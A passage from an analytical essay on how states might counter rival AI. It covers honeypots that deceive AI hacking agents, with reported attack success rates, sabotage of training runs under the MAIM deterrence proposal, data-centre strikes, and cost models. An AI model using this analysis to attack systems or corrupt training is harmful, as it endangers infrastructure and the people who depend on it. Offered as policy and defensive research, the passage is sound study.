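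For AI, fast16 is a more useful precedent than Stuxnet because it didn't need to cause physical damage. A state could similarly try to corrupt the calculations that train a rival's model. Repeating the calculations on a second computer helps to detect this only if the attacker can't reach that computer too.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

In both cases, the attackers targeted something Iran particularly needed. Langner writes that Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without the system that isolated broken centrifuges. Simulations were similarly important if, as Albright believes, Iran had stopped physical tests of its weapon designs.

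The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes a capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes a military more effective, but as the military comes to depend on that technology, an enemy has more reason to attack it. She argues that this can make war more likely. If each side relies on computers that the other could disable, both have a reason to strike first, before they lose their own.

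The paradox applies to AI if a military reorganizes itself around AI. A headquarters that has replaced its staff with a model may be unable to plan at all when the model fails, while one that uses the model only to check its staff's work loses little. Depending on a system doesn't cancel out its benefits, though. Iran's valve system gave its enemies a target, but Iran would have enriched much less uranium without it. The best protection may be to keep some way of working without the AI, even though that gives up part of the savings.

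### How long flaws stay secret

The usefulness of a stockpile of zero-days depends on how long they remain unknown. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 of them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). On average, a flaw and the code to exploit it lasted 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile.

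Those figures describe flaws held in reserve. They can't be compared directly with Daniel Patt's estimate that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak effectiveness for two weeks, because the enemy can study a weapon that is in use. A zero-day may last for years while it is held in reserve, but only days after its first visible use.

AI has probably made the 2017 figures out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company delayed a general release and first gave the model to organizations that could repair the software, through Project Glasswing. AISLE, a security company, then found that much smaller models could identify some of the same flaws when given the relevant pieces of code, a much easier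 task than searching a whole program. Still, a state without the best model may be able to find many flaws if it can narrow down where to look.

If more people can find a flaw, its owner can't count on keeping it for seven years. Governments then have a reason to use their zero-days sooner or report them to the software's makers. Either would shrink the stockpiles, although AI could also refill them faster.

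### When more investment helps the defender

Researchers still disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. *Deception and Detection*, published in International Security, argues that defenders gain more from automation because attacking requires creative deception.

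Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggest that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), they argue that growing investment may help the attacker at first and the defender later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses:

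expected usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of flaws an attacker can use begins to fall once each side finds more than half of the flaws in a program. But an attacker may need only one, so the defender is not much safer until it finds almost all of them. AI could make such thorough searches practical. The developer also has full access to the code and can search it before releasing the program. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who starts early.

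The model assumes immediate repairs and no new flaws. In practice, updates introduce new flaws and some users install repairs late or never. Militaries may be especially slow if they have to test every change to a weapon before using it. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into computers, appeared in July 2026. By late August, criminals and spies were using it, and in some cases they gained extensive control of a system within hours. A defender that takes a month to install a repair doesn't benefit much from finding the flaw first.

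### Deceiving AI attackers

A defender that can't repair its software in time may be able to mislead the attacker instead. A honeypot is a decoy computer system built to draw attackers away from real ones and record what they do. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version designed for AI attackers. Before the attack, AI agents read a web application's code and plan decoys for it, such as fake pages and passwords. If anyone uses a decoy or tries certain known kinds of attack, the system identifies them as an attacker and sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

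The team used 40 web applications with serious known flaws but didn't tell the attackers what the flaws were. It then tried ARTEX on 20 new applications.

| Attacker | Applications | Broken into without decoys | Broken into with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

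Only 31 of the 40 runs in the second row's decoy test were valid, but the reduction is still large. Planning the decoys cost only about $2 per application. The attacks often still worked. In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real application stayed safe. Across two versions of the defence, it also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those 30, the same report correctly identified something else as a decoy.

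The experiment made each attacker easy to track. On the open internet, an attacker could change its address to look like a new visitor, and the system would have to catch it again. Sending the attacker to a copy also seems to matter. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes decoys that adapt to the attacker but leave the real weakness within reach, and these reduced successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent, though in a different test. In 18.8 percent of runs, they also tricked the attacker into revealing its API key, a password that gives access to an online service.

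Attackers are already adapting to decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gave AI attackers a limited budget and a way to estimate whether a target was a decoy, or honeypot. The attackers could abandon suspicious targets and spend the budget breaking into real ones. *Rouxii* (2026) also examines attackers that know the usual signs of a honeypot.

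Decoys could still help if they made attacks more expensive. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose to judge them this way. Most honeypots reset after each visit, so a returning attacker may notice that its files have disappeared. In their design, each attacker comes back to its own version of the decoy, with its earlier changes still in place. Ordinary software stores those changes, and a language model only writes replies that fit them. They would score a decoy by its deception exchange rate:

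exchange rate = attacker's weighted effort / defender's total cost

The attacker's effort includes the time it spends in the decoy, the commands it types and how often it returns. The defender's burden includes computing, energy, staff time and risk.

The team built and tested only part of this design. With that part, the defender's language model processed about 4,900 tokens (small pieces of text) per session, about 63 percent fewer than the roughly 13,100 in the team's own first version. The team did not test the separate, lasting version for each attacker or measure whether attackers spent more. Its one worked example gives an exchange rate of about 0.5, but the scales behind that number are arbitrary, so it doesn't mean the defender spent twice as much as the attacker.

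Cantelli-Forti and colleagues also explain why higher costs might not stop a state. An attack remains worthwhile as long as:

p × q × V > C

V is what the target is worth to the attacker, p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching it, q is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the result to be, and C is the cost of the attack. Suppose a target is worth $1 billion, p is 10 percent and q is 1. The attacker would spend up to $100 million. If decoys halve both p and q, the limit falls to $25 million, a drop that would deter most criminals but perhaps not a government. Against a government, decoys would mainly help the defender gain time and learn about the attacker's methods.

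## Could a state stop a rival's most advanced AI project by sabotage?

Jammers, decoys and honeypots work against AI that an opponent is already using. A state might instead try to stop the opponent from finishing its AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses this idea as the basis for a theory of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data.

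### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that major powers will sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence rather than wait for the rival to finish it. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. They argue that a state that alone possessed it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals wouldn't trust a promise never to use it against them, and they would be in danger if its developers lost control of it.

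"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious actions, starting with spying on the project. The next is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, much as fast16 corrupted engineers' simulations. A state could then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the building. At each step, the threat of a more serious attack gives the rival a reason to stop and negotiate.

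The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that MAIM instead relies on the threat to sabotage a project before it succeeds, and compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy targets because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the chips depend on fragile supply chains. They also hope that states exposed to each other's sabotage would come to prefer inspections.

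For sabotage to work, a state has to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to set it back far enough to matter. Its rival has to understand roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack also has to stay limited, because a major war could be worse for both sides than losing the AI race.

### Seeing a project in time

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI project to observe. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its leading American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold worries that the United States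 might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

Anthropic's recent disclosures support him. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer published data on the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model was well ahead of anything Anthropic had released. The public could compare the August model with its predecessors only months later, and only because the company chose to publish the figures. The article also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that people often overestimate the computing behind its models. Most of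 the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. A foreign analyst who judged these models by the size of Anthropic's data centres could easily have been wrong.

Intelligence agencies may know more than the public does, especially if security is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. Arnold thinks this helps China more than the United States, because Chinese AI companies have close ties to a government with few limits on counterintelligence at home. If he is right, China would know more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones, and the deterrence would be lopsided. A spy inside a laboratory could also steal its methods, and the victim can't easily tell whether the spy wants to monitor the project or copy it.

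### Deciding when to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. One of their critics, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections.

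Even slow recursive self-improvement might have no obvious starting point. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls this a "salami slicing problem" because a developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI research does seem to be changing gradually. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic describes AI as automating more and more of the work of building its successors, and proposes to publish the share of research that AI performs. A threshold of 90 percent, for example, would be clearer than "entirely by themselves", but a rival would have to trust the company's own count.

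Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each AI company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki's limits are also voluntary, and a state that wanted to use them to decide when to attack would have to find a way to measure the loss of a rival's secret model.

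Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, though, because a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company might cross a vague line in its own research without realizing that a foreign government considers the work a threat.

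### Strikes on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Before the war, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most people considered missile attacks on data centres "beyond the pale". On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fortune (2026) reported that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another drone landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

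Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that Amazon has contracts with both the Pentagon and the Israeli armed forces. It adds that such strikes use up the defenders' stocks of air-defence missiles.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to keep services running if one zone fails. The attack took two of the three Emirati zones offline. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. On 30 April Amazon expected the recovery to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the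 Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

On 15 September, six and a half months after the attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was also still offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. But most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach.

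Other attacks are less well documented. The Revolutionary Guard claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Bahrain confirmed a strike on Batelco, a telecommunications company that works with AWS. Noon Post, citing Bloomberg, reports that Israel and the United States hit two data centres in Tehran early in the war, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

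The war showed that drones can put large data centres out of action for more than half a year. But a developer with chips elsewhere could move its work there, as some AWS customers did, so repair time is a poor guide to how long a strike would delay an AI project.

### How much delay a strike would buy

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capability. A bomb can't destroy an algorithm that researchers remember and have stored in several places, or a model's weights if the company keeps copies at another site.

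The computing needed for a single training run may be fairly easy to find again. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training. With 30,000 such chips:

training time = 10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

These chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre. A company that lost its main site could therefore repeat a run of this size at a much smaller site.

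Final training runs are only part of the work, because researchers also test ideas by training many experimental models. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Losing chips would therefore slow the search for better algorithms, even if the company could still train its next model. If an attack destroys a fraction f of a developer's computing and replacing it takes time T, a rough estimate of the delay is:

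delay = T × (1 − (1 − f)^α)

Here α measures how much the pace of research depends on computing. If α is 1, halving the computing halves the pace. If α is 0.5, halving the computing slows research by about 29 percent. Nobody knows the true value, but the estimate shows how much it matters. If replacing the chips takes a year:

| Share of computing destroyed | Delay if α = 1 | Delay if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
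| 20% | 2.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | 8.2 months |

Public estimates put the American lead over China at three to seven months. On these assumptions, eliminating a three-month lead would require China to destroy 25 percent of the computing that American developers use if α is 1, or 44 percent if α is 0.5. For a seven-month lead, the figures are 58 and 83 percent. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, so attacking only the leading company would achieve less because the others would carry on. Replacing the destroyed computing could take longer than a year. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce, so a developer that lost its chips might struggle to rent others.

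Covert sabotage could delay a rival's project longer than bombing if the rival spent months looking for errors in its own research. It might also leave the rival with a working model that pursues the wrong objectives, which could be more dangerous than the model the attacker wanted to stop.

### Dispersing and burying data centres

An attacker could slow a rival's AI project by targeting resources other than chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a model in which a country's AI depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and a shortage of any of these can stop its growth. A country with plenty of chips but barely enough electricity would probably lose more from an attack on its power supply than from one on its chips. The model doesn't yet produce numbers. It also leaves out improvements in training methods, which Kaplan considers the main source of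 recent progress, so it may exaggerate how much an attacker gains by destroying equipment.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the MAIM proposal within weeks, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit all of the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to a plan to disrupt a single exceptional project that needs several huge sites.

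Spreading the project over several sites would make even that harder, as long as the sites are far enough apart. The Emirati zones were separate enough to survive an ordinary breakdown, but not a coordinated attack. Splitting a single training run between distant sites is more difficult, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Wildeford and Delaney expect decentralized training to make this less of an obstacle.

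They also suggest putting data centres underground. The Emirates is considering this, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the very largest sites are too big and hot to bury easily, but a 40-megawatt site would be easier to bury. It would still need power lines and somewhere to release its heat, and an attacker could target those instead. Dispersal and burial would probably defeat a small strike, but not a long campaign by a major power willing to fight a war.

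The MAIM proposal advises states against protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a serious escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state refuses to negotiate and hardens its project, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But after the strikes in the Gulf, any company within range of drones has an ordinary reason to protect its buildings. A rival that saw new concrete and air defences couldn't tell whether the owner feared an Iranian attack or was preparing to build superintelligence.

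Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite approach. In his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, while each hid, dispersed and protected its own and invested enough to avoid falling far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr admits that promises would be hard to trust in a crisis. But if an attack would achieve little, neither side has to rely much on the other's promise.

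### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Even if sabotage worked, the threat of it might not persuade a rival to stop. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys, so it may as well try. A developer that cares only about expected gains will continue if:

(1 − q) × V > K + q × L

V is the value of the project succeeding, q is the chance that sabotage stops it, K is the project's cost, and L is any further harm from the attack. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 5 and L is zero. Even if sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project, the developer should continue, because the expected value of 10 exceeds the cost of 5. The developer should give up only if that chance is above 95 percent.

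Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat would force a determined rival to spend money on protection, which raises K, and might steer it away from the riskiest kinds of research. States could also raise L by threatening to escalate to harm beyond the loss of the project, but that makes a wider war more likely.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would take this risk. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja credit the same kind of vague threat with protecting the American power grid. If they are right, it may protect data centres too, which would make MAIM much harder to enforce against the United States. The strikes in 2026 don't settle the question, because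 they took place in a war that had already begun and Iran has no nuclear weapons.

Rehman and colleagues also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and attacks too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce it. They are right that states could attack each other's AI without such a doctrine, but a public commitment to attack could make an ordinary cyber intrusion look like the start of something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. That is true if the only aim is to break the project, but a secret attack disguised as an accident can't serve as a warning to stop.

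### Preventing an AI system or defeating it in use

MAIM is meant to prevent a system from being built, while the countermeasures used in Ukraine make existing systems less effective. An enemy can jam or deceive a drone or targeting system because it has to take in information from the battlefield. A model in development may have no contact with the enemy, so a saboteur has to reach its computers, staff, training data or suppliers.

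The two approaches also fail in different ways. If a jammer fails against one drone, its operators can adjust it before the next attack. A state that attacks an AI project too late may not get another chance if the finished system gives its owner overwhelming power. But if the state attacks early, the rival has more time to rebuild.

The case for striking first depends heavily on whether anyone could resist the finished system. Wildeford and Delaney think a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its weapons to retaliate even against a state with superintelligence. They also expect that China could steal an American model's weights, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything. Mazarr doubts there will be one decisive moment, because he expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly across fields. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few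 months into an enormous advantage. If they are right, a state could not safely wait to see whether its countermeasures worked, because it could not test them on a superintelligent system until its rival had built one.

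## When is it cheaper to counter a rival's AI than to match it?

A state that is behind in AI can't spend the same money on both countermeasures and better models. To choose between them, it has to estimate how much stronger its own AI would become if it spent the money on models, and what its rival would pay to undo the countermeasure. American officials faced a similar problem in the 1980s when deciding whether to build defences against Soviet missiles.

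### Nitze's test for missile defence

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, was a programme to develop such defences. Critics feared that the Soviet Union could add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, responded by proposing a test in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that Nitze required any new defence to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add offence. Nitze warned that a system that failed the test could set off a build-up of missiles and countermeasures.

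The test uses a cost-exchange ratio:

ratio = cost of adding one unit of defence / cost of the offence that offsets it

A defence passes if the ratio of its cost to the attacker's cost is below one. "At the margin" means that only the cost of the next unit counts. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 million and stops one warhead, while an extra warhead costs $30 million. The ratio is 0.67, so the defence passes even if it took $50 billion to develop. But if a $2 million decoy can use up an interceptor, the ratio is 10 and the defence fails.

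The real ratio was disputed. *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes a Soviet source who put the price of an efficient countermeasure system at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of Star Wars, but argues that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged. Nobody could settle it because the defences did not exist yet. Estimates for attacks on military AI have the same problem.

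Costlow argues that failing Nitze's test shouldn't automatically rule out a defence. The test assumes that the adversary knows the cost ratio, wants to spend the money and can afford to. He points out that the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion and that a weapon able to sink it surely costs far less, yet the United States still builds carriers. A country may reasonably pay more to protect a city than its enemy pays to threaten it. He is right that a bad ratio doesn't make a defence worthless. But Nitze also wanted to know whether the other side would keep building, and we can't determine that from the value of an American city.

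The same distinction applies to countermeasures against AI. Stuxnet had a poor cost ratio for its makers, though the delay it caused may still have been worth the money. The ring attacks on KataGo had a very good ratio. We can't tell from either ratio whether the attacker could have gained more by spending the money on something else.

### An illustrative contest model

A simple model can compare the two uses of the money. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real country. A leader has strength a, a follower has strength b, and the follower's chance of prevailing is:

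b / (a + b)

The follower has enough money to add Δ to its own strength. Alternatively, it can spend the money on countermeasures that remove a fraction f of the leader's strength. Its chance then becomes one of the following:

building: (b + Δ) / (a + b + Δ)

countering: b / ((1 − f)a + b)

It is easier to compare the odds, which are the follower's strength divided by the leader's. Building gives odds of (b + Δ)/a, and countering gives b/((1 − f)a). These are equal when:

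f = Δ / (b + Δ)

The leader's strength, a, cancels out, so the fraction of it that a countermeasure must remove depends only on the follower's current strength and how much more strength its money would buy.

Suppose the leader's strength, a, is 100, the follower's strength, b, is 50, and building would add Δ = 20 to the follower's strength. The follower starts with a 33 percent chance of winning. Building raises this to 70/170, or 41 percent. Countering does better only if it removes more than 20/70, or 29 percent, of the leader's strength. If capability costs four times as much, the same money adds only 5 units and the threshold falls to 5/55, or 9 percent. A state that can't buy advanced chips or hire enough researchers may therefore do well with a fairly modest countermeasure.

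### Weakness alone is not a reason to counter

Many people assume that countermeasures always suit the weaker side. In this model, if every unit of capability costs the same, the opposite is true:

| Follower's strength (leader = 100) | Starting chance | Chance after adding 20 | Share of the leader's strength that countering must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 17% | 29% | 50% |
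| 50 | 33% | 41% | 29% |
| 90 | 47% | 52% | 18% |

Adding 20 units triples the strength of a follower that starts with 10, but increases the strength of one that starts with 90 by less than a quarter. A very weak state therefore needs an extraordinary countermeasure to do as well as it would by building.

This result depends on prices and budgets. If a follower with a strength of 20 has to pay four times as much for capability, its money buys only 5 units and its threshold falls from 50 to 20 percent. If each state has a budget that would add 40 percent to its own strength, the threshold is 29 percent for all of them. A weak state has a good case for countermeasures when capability is unusually expensive for it or when it has found an unusually good countermeasure.

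The kind of countermeasure also matters. Exploiting a flaw shared by every copy of the leader's model could remove a fraction of the leader's total strength, while a decoy that draws one missile removes a fixed amount. If removing a fixed amount of strength costs the same as building it, countermeasures favor the stronger side. Suppose the leader has 100 units of strength, the follower has 50, and either can spend 20 units of money to add 20 units to its own strength or remove 20 from its opponent's. The follower does better by building, which gives it a 41 percent chance of winning, against 38 percent for countering. The leader does better by countering, which raises its chance to 77 percent, against 71 percent for building.

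### What economists have learned about sabotage

Economists have studied a similar choice in the workplace. If a firm promotes whoever performs best, an employee can get ahead by working harder or by spoiling a colleague's work. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that firms can reduce this kind of behaviour by narrowing the differences in pay. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the later research, express the underlying condition in general terms. A contestant keeps adding sabotage until:

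increase in the chance of winning × (value of winning − value of losing) = cost of the extra sabotage

A smaller prize discourages sabotage but also honest effort. So a government has more reason both to build AI and to sabotage a rival's if it believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will win everything.

Countering also becomes less attractive when there are more rivals. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because the saboteur pays the whole cost of weakening one rival, but all the other contestants benefit. In the contest model, suppose a third state has a strength of 50, the same as the follower. The follower starts with a 25 percent chance and can raise it to 32 percent by building. To do as well by countering, it must remove 43 percent of the leader's strength, up from 29 percent with only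 two states. That would also raise the third state's chance to 32 percent, although the third state has spent nothing.

A countermeasure that works against every rival's AI avoids this problem. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory experiment in which each act of sabotage harmed all of a player's opponents, and the number of contestants made no difference. Exploiting a flaw common to many language models might work the same way, though the attacker's own models would probably have the flaw too.

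Some evidence supports the idea that the weaker side sabotages more. In the judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters committed more of the fouls that count as sabotage, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the victims. Chowdhury and Gürtler also report a study of German professional football that offers an explanation. If stronger teams get more out of each unit of ordinary effort, weaker teams put in less of it and turn to sabotage instead. This corresponds to the case in the contest model where capability costs the weaker side more. However, studies of football and horse racing suggest that sabotage is more common between closely matched contestants, which fits the table above, where near-equals have the lowest threshold.

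Nearly all of this evidence comes from sports and laboratories, where referees or experimenters enforce the rules. In some experiments, fear of retaliation also discouraged sabotage, but this required victims to know who was responsible, and a victim of data poisoning might never find out. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that economists had hardly studied defences against sabotage, which are half of the contest over AI.

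### Does countering require capable AI?

The main objection to relying on countermeasures is that finding weaknesses in a rival's AI and fixing those in one's own may itself require capable AI. A follower would then have to invest in capable AI anyway.

To include this in the contest model, suppose a countermeasure removes a fraction F of the leader's strength when an equal uses it, but only F × b/a when a weaker state does. A follower with a strength of 50 needs to remove 29 percent, so F has to be at least 57 percent, which is demanding but possible. A follower with a strength of 20 needs to remove 50 percent, so F would have to be 250 percent. Even a countermeasure that would let an equal completely disable the leader's AI would not be enough for this follower.

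The objection applies to some countermeasures more than others. Jammers, inflatable guns and fibre-optic cable require no AI. A better model should help most in searching an opponent's software for unknown flaws. Smaller models matched some of Mythos's discoveries, which Grossman and Goldman cite in favour of "good enough" AI, but those models had help in knowing where to look. A follower without good intelligence about its target would have a harder time finding flaws, and the leader can use its better model to repair them first.

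Some tasks also take less computing power than others. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy exaggerates how closely military danger follows the computing used to train a model. Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Someone in China has compiled a set of images, called Zhousidun, for training a model to recognize radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

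These examples weaken the objection, since a state can build useful AI for a narrow countermeasure without matching the frontier. They also weaken the case for countering, because the same state could match a narrow military function just as cheaply. For example, a navy that wants to recognize ships can train a model to do it without building a frontier language model or attacking someone else's.

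### Geist's case for deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that deception can keep up with better machines. His book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) responds to the fear that AI will soon find every mobile missile launcher and submarine, which would let a state destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains Geist's two main reasons for doubting that AI will find them all.

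An enemy can corrupt the data an analyst relies on. If some reports are false, the analyst needs a theory about which to ignore, and that theory can't come from the reports themselves. More reports won't help if the theory is wrong. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) add in *Military Deception* that mistaken assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI.

Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Combining more data can rule out mistaken pictures of the battlefield, but the computing required can grow faster than anyone can supply it. Suppose a satellite passes over an area three times and sees ten identical vehicles each time. To follow them, an analyst has to decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. The number of possible combinations is:

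(10!)² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³

With 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ possibilities. A sensible program would skip those that require a truck to travel farther than it could between passes. But an opponent can add decoys and move its vehicles to keep as many possibilities open as it can.

The side that is hiding also knows its own equipment, so it can simulate the enemy's search and test decoys against that simulation, while the searcher has to work from incomplete and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal suggest using two competing models, one that generates false sensor signals and one that tries to tell them from real ones, with each improving in response to the other. They call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine". It could also add false features to genuine signals, so that the enemy never collects a clean example to learn from.

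Lin thinks highly of the book but points out two limits to the argument from computer science. The calculations are impossibly long only in the worst cases, and the problems on a real battlefield may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and computers can often find one much faster than they can find the best answer.

Better recognition can also make deception much more expensive. Imagine 20 missile launchers hidden among 180 decoys. A model that flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys will flag 18 of each, so an attacker that fires one missile at each flagged target wastes half its missiles. If a better model flags only 1 percent of the decoys, the hider needs 1,800 of them to waste as many missiles. The hider would probably do better to improve its decoys. Whether deception keeps up then depends on whether improving the decoys costs less than improving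 the model.

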